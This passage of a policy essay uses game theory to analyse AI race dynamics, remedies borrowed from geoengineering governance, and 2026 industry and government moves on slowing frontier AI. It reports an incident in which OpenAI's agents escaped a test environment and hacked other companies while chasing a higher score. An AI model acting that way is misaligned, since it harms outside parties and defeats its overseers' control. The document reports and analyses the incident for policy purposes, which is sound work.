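| For leading to beat following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For the leader to gain, compared with nobody deploying | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| For the two players together to gain | 112.5 | 212.5 |

If the system is worth 50 and a catastrophe costs 200, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of system values from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region without making anyone more cautious. Askell and colleagues had already written in 2019 that the winner of a race might consider its own system worse than building nothing.

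The pressure increases if each player believes it is the safer one. Suppose a developer gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70%. With D at 200, deploying in its rival's place reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 20, which is more than the cost of deployment. It would then rather deploy a system worth nothing than let its rival go first. If both players think this way, at least one of them is wrong. Tan connects this belief to the unilateralist's curse, but one developer may really be safer than the other. Amodei likewise wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

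### Making the leader pay or share

The first of Tan's two remedies is to make the leader deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's equations, a liability of 2D, or 400 in the example, makes the leader as cautious as someone who counted both players' losses. He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

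But his equations multiply the penalty by the chance of failure, as if the leader paid only after a failure. In his text, the leader loses the money for deploying without a certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the leader is certain to lose it, a deposit of 80 is enough in the example. That is still eight times the cost of deployment, and someone would need the power to make a powerful company or state pay it.

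The other remedy is to share the prize, which makes losing less frightening. In the example, the follower would need 44% of the value to remove the suicide region. At 50%, neither player would have a reason to lead, since the follower would get the same prize without paying for deployment. Each would wait for the other, and free-riding would replace the race. Tan accepts this excess delay as a margin of safety.

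Prize-sharing also conflicts with his assumption that the winner would completely dominate everyone else. A winner that powerful could break a promise to share, so its rivals might not believe the promise and might keep racing. Prize-sharing is more plausible if several countries or companies would still have some power after the race.

### Does holding back leave the danger unchanged?

The harm cancels out of the follower's decision only if the follower faces the same danger whatever it does. Tan compares AI with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But in his nuclear case the alternative to striking is continued peace, whereas in his AGI case the alternative to deploying is letting a rival deploy. If a player believed that its rival would hold back too, the alternative would be that nobody deploys, and the size of the catastrophe would matter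 again.

Even a rival that is certain to go ahead may do so more slowly if nobody is close behind. Tan assumes that more time for research makes success more likely. Suppose that when one developer holds back, the other waits until its chance of success is 90% instead of 80%. If the harm from a catastrophe, D, is 200, leading now beats following only if the system is worth more than 37.5, compared with 12.5 if the rival doesn't slow down. If D is 400, the threshold rises to 62.5, so greater danger does deter developers from leading.

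A second system can also add its own danger. In Tan's model the game ends when one player deploys, but real companies often release similar systems within months of each other. If each has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 28%, or 1.85 times the risk from one. In the earlier two-developer example, a cautious developer with H at 8 would expect a payoff of −12.8 if it joined in and −10 if it stopped, so it should stop even though its rival will not.

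Tan is right that the scale of a catastrophe alone won't stop a race when both sides are certain to continue and a single system is enough to create all of the danger. Many real decisions fail to meet at least one of these conditions, particularly while developers are releasing a series of models rather than one decisive system.

### When danger does make cooperation possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a probability x of building AGI first, where x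 is less than half.

If one country keeps to the normal pace, the other gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, before counting the risk. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16. If the expected harm is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the expected harm is 20, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither country wants to accelerate first.

Restraint isn't guaranteed even then, because each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to. In that case the harm cancels, as in Tan's model. Tan says the RAND model describes the choice before a race has begun, while his describes a race already under way.

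The RAND model has no free drivers. Each country always prefers both going at a normal pace to both accelerating, because its chance of winning is the same and the risk is lower. The model can therefore show why two countries fail to reach an agreement they both want, but it can't represent a country that doesn't want one.

In a longer version, the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI, and if one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. Suppose the expected harm is 10, and in any round without AGI a country earns 3 if both keep to the normal pace, 4 if it alone accelerates and 2 if both do. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping an agreement to stay at the normal pace is worth 87 and breaking it is worth 71.4. If the chance is 80%, keeping it is worth 60.75 and breaking it 63.7. Countries may therefore find it easier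 to keep an agreement while AGI still seems distant, provided they can see when somebody breaks it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game. If such a system could overpower a nuclear-armed rival, building one could provoke a war, and losing control of it would be disastrous. Even success could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understood these risks would race only because it expected its rival to.

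In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude from this that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

The trust a developer needs in its rival depends heavily on the payoffs. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer should stop if the chance that its rival stops is greater than 4/(H − 2). This threshold is 67% when H is 8, 20% when H is 22 and 10% when H is 42. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier because it requires less trust. But if the chance that the rival stops is zero, as Tan assumes, no amount of danger is enough.

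Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would change its decision.

They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, and they think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. That distinction is harder to draw if superintelligence comes from companies that sell everyday AI products and use each model to help build the next.

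A blog post by act65 (2025), *Why AGI is not like climate change*, is more pessimistic. Overfishing eventually empties the sea, so fishing fleets can see the damage and have less to gain by cheating. A leading AI developer's advantage may instead grow, and other companies can't easily see its safety failures. The post also offers a counter-argument: a developer who loses control of its system gains nothing, so visible evidence of failures could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Some such evidence appeared in July 2026.

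### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic had already explained in June why it would not stop alone. It argued that a pause by one lab would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others (Quartz, 2026). A player in an assurance game would want these conditions, but Anthropic did not promise to stop if they were met.

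On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow a race. OpenAI's pause is weak evidence against this, although a company might stop briefly to fix its own security without wanting to slow down in general.

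A week later, AI company employees published their joint statement to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", which did not commit signatories to stopping. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives, and that the tools they asked for were meant for use only if a slowdown became necessary. OpenAI's response, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

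Days before the employees' statement, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the US government to protect open-source AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign but, as Willison (2026) noted, it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. A company can sincerely want the power to slow training and still oppose limits on releasing model weights, which nobody can take back once they are public.

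On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

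None of them proposed to stop. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, and he thinks not building AI would deprive people of enormous benefits. So whether a developer would prefer that everyone stopped depends on what stopping means. Amodei prefers a slower pace for everyone to the current one, but he would probably prefer the current pace to a permanent ban.

He also argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Raschka's comparison of publicly available models suggests that this lead is about three months, which would allow only a short slowdown.

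David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promoted the view that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them.

His test can't show whether they are sincere. In the two-developer example, even a developer that badly wants everyone to stop does better by continuing if its rival does. A fairer test would be whether a company accepts arrangements that would expose it if it cheated.

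### What the companies did

Anthropic did accept one such arrangement. It agreed to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This is better evidence than an endorsement on social media, because such access would be awkward for a company that planned to break an agreement. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be costly too, but a company may have several reasons to delay a share sale.

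Other evidence points towards a continuing race, including Anthropic's enormous spending on computing. This spending shows that the industry had not yet begun to act as if a general slowdown was likely. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's statements were false, because a company that would stop if others did still needs computers until they do.

Companies commit to little when their statements depend on conditions that may never be met. Berkowitz suggests that supporting safety publicly may have been the industry's only way to avoid stricter rules written by others. A slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would benefit from an agreement too, so self-interest doesn't settle whether the statements are sincere.

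The record since 2023 gives some reason for doubt. Musk signed that year's open letter calling for a pause, and his company xAI went on to build frontier models. OpenAI said powerful AI needed regulation and continued to roll out GPT-4. Because no general pause happened, we would expect both actions from a player in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

| Actor | Main evidence | What fits best |
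|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused to pause alone, supports a slower pace for all, accepted outside evaluators | Assurance game by its own account, though a prisoner's dilemma is possible |
| OpenAI | Supports a slower pace, paused training after its agents escaped | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game |
| Google DeepMind and Musk's company | Their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay | A race, with too little evidence to say which kind |
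| Moonshot and Zhipu | Publish the weights of strong models soon after the leaders' releases | Competitors trying to catch up, or free drivers |
| Any developer that relies on safety research it didn't help pay for | Gets the benefit without the cost | Free rider, whatever its position on a pause |

The Chinese companies are the hardest to classify. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, but we can't infer from their silence what Moonshot or Zhipu would do if American companies stopped. Publishing weights helps them compete, so they may be racing rather than free-driving. A developer that shared Yann LeCun's low estimate of the risk and acted on it would be a clearer example of a free driver, because it would see little reason to stop even if everyone else did.

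### One developer that can't afford to stop

A developer can also become a free driver reluctantly. Suppose a developer in the prisoner's dilemma, with H at 4, has borrowed heavily and signed long contracts for computing, so stopping now costs it an extra 3. It gets −3 if everyone stops and −2 if everyone goes ahead. It still thinks the system is just as dangerous, but now it would rather everyone went ahead, and it would go ahead even if its rivals stopped.

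Suppose its rival is a cautious developer with H at 8 and no debts. The cautious developer would happily stop if it could trust the other to stop too, but it knows that the other can't afford to. If joining in adds no further danger, the cautious developer gets −6 by going ahead and −10 by stopping alone, so it goes ahead and both developers race.

The same can happen in a larger industry. If nine of ten developers would stop once all the others did, but the tenth would not, all ten may go ahead. The nine already want an agreement, and more trust would not reduce the tenth's debts. An outsider might still try to build trust, because all ten would look like competitors in a race. Cancelling the tenth's debts would help, because it would then want a general stop too. It would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others would also need a way to enforce it.

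## Which remedies for geoengineering could restrain unilateral AI?

Most remedies for a free driver in geoengineering have a rough equivalent in AI policy, and some of the equivalents look stronger. A frontier developer needs chips that few companies can make, and it usually answers to a government that can order it to stop, while a state that wants to cool the planet has no government above it. But none of these remedies works well once a developer has published a model's weights.

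### Approval before anyone builds

Weitzman's assembly would require three quarters of the votes to add more cooling. The closest AI proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

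The two conditions deal with different problems. Requiring scientific consensus would guard against a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe. Requiring public support matters even when everyone agrees on the risk, because people may not want to bear that risk for the sake of the benefits, which is the usual complaint against a free driver.

The signatories did not specify how broad the consensus must be, which greatly affects how often a good system would be approved. Suppose 20 experts judge a system independently and each is right 84% of the time, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse. A good system would pass 92% of the time if three quarters of them must approve, but only 36% of the time if nine tenths must. A harmful system would almost never pass at either threshold.

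Like Weitzman, the signatories leave open who would enforce the result against a superpower.

The assembly's main attraction was that most countries lose nothing when geoengineering is restrained, so there are no large losses to divide. Holding back AI is different because almost every country gives up something, such as faster medical research or cheaper services. Suppose a delay reduces risk enough to make each of three countries 20 better off, but the country with the leading AI companies loses 45 and the other two lose 5 each. The total gain is 60 and the total loss is 55, so the three together should want the delay. But overall the leading country loses 25 while the others gain 15 each, so they have to argue about how to share the losses, just as they do over emission cuts.

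### A ban that inspectors can check

The climate non-use agreement would commit governments to stop developing solar geoengineering, but its core commitments include no inspections. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a similar aim. In it, more than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, urged governments to agree on international limits to prevent unacceptable risks from AI.

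The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would monitor training above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. People could keep using today's safe applications.

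Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep the chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single hidden group of that size would be of little use to someone trying to evade the limit. A hundred such groups could do it in 18 days if their operators could link them efficiently, so inspectors would also need to track where chips go after they leave the factory.

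Better training methods are harder to control than chips, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to detect a few researchers developing a better method. If such methods made training three times as efficient every year, then after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The draft agreement therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that technical advances could still weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

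The argument for a ban also applies to AI, but in a different form. Campaigners against solar geoengineering hope to stop anyone from building the aircraft it would require. Frontier AI already exists, and powerful models are public, so an AI treaty could only freeze development and limit the computers available to run the models people have downloaded.

Members of an AI treaty could restrain countries that stay out more effectively than members of a geoengineering treaty could. The country most eager to use solar geoengineering could ignore a ban and build its own planes. A country outside an AI treaty would need advanced chips, and members could refuse to supply them. This would work well against a small state, but much less well against the United States or China.

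### Threatening to sabotage the driver

Counter-geoengineering would let another country undo a free driver's cooling. In AI, a rival could instead sabotage the project before it produced anything.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals damage the project. They might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, attack the data centre itself. Each state expects this response, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe states are already approaching this situation, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage.

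The logic resembles that of the earlier game, in which country B's ability to warm the planet kept country A from cooling it. As in that game, the threat must outweigh the prize to work. Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 150 if it succeeded. A one-in-three chance of losing everything to sabotage would remove the expected profit. If success were worth 1,000, that chance would have to be 90%. The threat is therefore weakest against the project that rivals fear most, unless they are prepared to risk a war.

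Critics doubt that rivals could tell when to act. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it. Katzke and Futerman, who wrote before Hendrycks and colleagues published their strategy, thought a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide. Both could be right, since a rival might know a huge data centre exists without knowing how close the project there is to success.

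The other main worry is escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether threats to destroy AI projects would make the world more stable. A government might treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war, and a developer that expected a strike would have a reason to hurry, hide its work or move it underground.

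Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this, and want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, as it has with nuclear weapons. That is true, but the nuclear powers also came close to war by accident, and they knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, whereas states may not recognise a dangerous advance in AI.

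Transparency would help with both problems, but a state that lets rivals look inside its data centres has already accepted some of the inspection a treaty would need. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) may be most useful as a reason to negotiate, as counter-geoengineering sometimes was in Heyen and colleagues' model.

Deterrence would not restrain criminals or terrorists, who have no data centre to attack. To stop them, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, in which states would track chips, protect model weights from theft and make companies screen out malicious users.

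### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Lloyd and Oppenheimer wanted a club of up to thirty states to manage geoengineering. A club for frontier AI could start with just the United States and China, because their governments have authority over the companies that build nearly all of the strongest models, including companies that publish their models' weights. If both governments wanted a limit, they could impose it on almost every leading developer today.

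So far, the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They did so during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but superintelligence isn't necessarily its main subject. President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

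The incident channel could be valuable on its own. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But neither government has accepted any limit on what its developers may build.

How much more they need to agree on depends on how long it will take to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very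 hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He supports coordinating with China on safety but wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports. Those restrictions could give the United States more time to slow down without losing its lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is another way to hold China back.

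A deal between two governments would leave everyone else without a vote, as Cold War agreements on shared risks often did. Each government can stop its own companies and pressure small states, but the deal would fail if one of the two was the free driver, because neither can easily stop the other.

### Paying for restraint

Other countries could in principle pay a free driver not to geoengineer. In the three-country example above, the country with the leading AI companies loses 25 from a delay, and the other two gain 30 between them. They could pay it between 25 and 30 to accept the delay and still come out ahead.

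Paying a developer to delay its next model would be expensive, given how much companies such as Anthropic have promised to spend on computing, although the developer could keep selling its current model and so would not need full compensation. Payments might also attract more claimants. Few countries could build a fleet of high-altitude aircraft just to be paid not to use it, but an AI company can much more easily announce an ambitious training run, and outsiders would not know whether it had ever meant to go ahead.

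Most AI proposals work in the opposite direction, with the winner paying the losers. Under *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), companies would promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Like Tan's prize-sharing, this could make losing a race less frightening. It would do little to restrain a true free driver, which isn't worried about losing and might be just as eager to build if it had to give up a modest share of its profits.

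Some rewards for caution come from employees rather than governments. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field by being ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices.

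### When the driver has a government

Remedies for geoengineering have to restrain states, but most AI developers are companies. Their own governments can inspect, fine or stop them without a treaty.

The US government took a gentler approach in September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A free driver can easily accept such terms because it still judges its own project.

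Two months later, Amodei proposed something firmer. His outline for American legislation has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
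- The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The last of these comes closest to solving the free-driver problem, because the most eager developer would no longer decide for everyone in its country. Lifland supports it but expects officials to make contested judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Liability makes a developer count some of the losses it imposes on others but, as with Tan's deposit, no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

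The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. It is meant to keep AI models from building their successors so quickly that people lose track of what is happening. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how much delay the waiting period would cause, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

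| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months (60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his are highly uncertain. But Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, far more than a 60-day wait would provide in the forecasting model.

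Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's group calculates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

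If AI becomes dangerous past a threshold that nobody can locate, going slightly slower does little good. It helps more if the danger grows gradually and the extra weeks let researchers find and fix problems. The voluntary measures also let Anthropic and its evaluators find out whether a waiting period works before Congress requires one.

Other people object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. This is a good argument against voluntary pacing but a weaker one against Amodei's later plan, which would give the final decision to the government. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan has so far had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

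### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a joint declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Dutch government's online copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. China, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions. SpaceX, Moonshot and Zhipu appear on neither list.

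The signatories promised to develop common ways to evaluate frontier models and to warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to have the ability to shut down any model "within their control", including during training. This precaution is sensible for a private model, but it excludes copies of published weights, which nobody can shut down. The developers only acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that open weights have benefits worth preserving.

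Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they set no common limit on how much risk is acceptable. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Its most useful parts, on sharing test results and incident reports, don't need enforcement, because a developer that honestly wants to avoid a catastrophe benefits from seeing other people's findings. The declaration could therefore help with the unilateralist's curse, but it wouldn't stop a free driver, who can read the same reports and still go ahead.

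### What inspectors could see

Any agreement between rivals depends on what each can observe. A large solar geoengineering programme would be hard to hide, and observers could tell what the flights were for, since there is no other reason to release sulphur dioxide 20 km up.

Large data centres are at least as easy to find. They take years to build and use enormous amounts of power, and outsiders have already compared the capacity of Chinese and American sites. Governments can also track the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and requiring chips that can report their location.

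But it is much harder to tell what a data centre is being used for. Its operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a dangerous model the next. Inspectors would need access to the site or its records, and a company or state might refuse for fear of exposing its secrets.

| | Solar geoengineering | Training a frontier model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
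| What outsiders can see | Aircraft, airfields and sulphur plumes | Chip shipments, power use and data centres | The release itself, and some very large sites that run copies |
| What they could miss | Small experiments | The purpose of the computing, and better training methods | Private copies, changes to the safeguards and most misuse |
| What they could do about it | Pressure the operator to stop the flights | Cut off chips or power, or order the developer to stop | Repair weaknesses and catch some of the people who misuse the model |

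A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it well still takes expensive hardware, so keeping track of chips could limit large-scale misuse for a while. As smaller models catch up, ordinary computers will be enough to run them, and there are too many of those for inspectors to visit. The important decision about published weights therefore comes before release, when a government can still test the model and refuse permission.

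### Which remedy suits which actor

A free driver knows what it wants, so restraining it requires someone with the power to stop it. A mistaken optimist would stop if it had better information. Developers in a race may already want to stop but need proof that their rivals will too.

| Remedy | Free driver | Mistaken optimist | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support before building | Works only if a government enforces the result | Good fit, because other people's judgements can correct its own | Works only if it binds every serious competitor |
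| Limits on training, with inspections | Works if members can cut off its chips or otherwise force it to comply | Prevents mistakes but may also block good projects | Best fit, because each side can check that the others have stopped |
| Threat of sabotage | Might deter a state, at some risk of war | Poor fit, because an attack corrects nobody's judgement | Might deter both sides, or make them hurry and hide |
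| Agreement between the United States and China | Works on companies and small states, but not if one of the two is the driver | Helps if they share evidence and incident reports | Good fit if each can verify what the other does |
| Payments and shared gains | Payments could buy restraint but may attract false claims | Poor fit, because information is cheaper and more useful | Sharing the prize helps if rivals trust the winner to pay |
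| National control over developers | Best fit when the driver is a company | Good fit if independent testers can overrule the developer | Can end a race within one country but not between countries |
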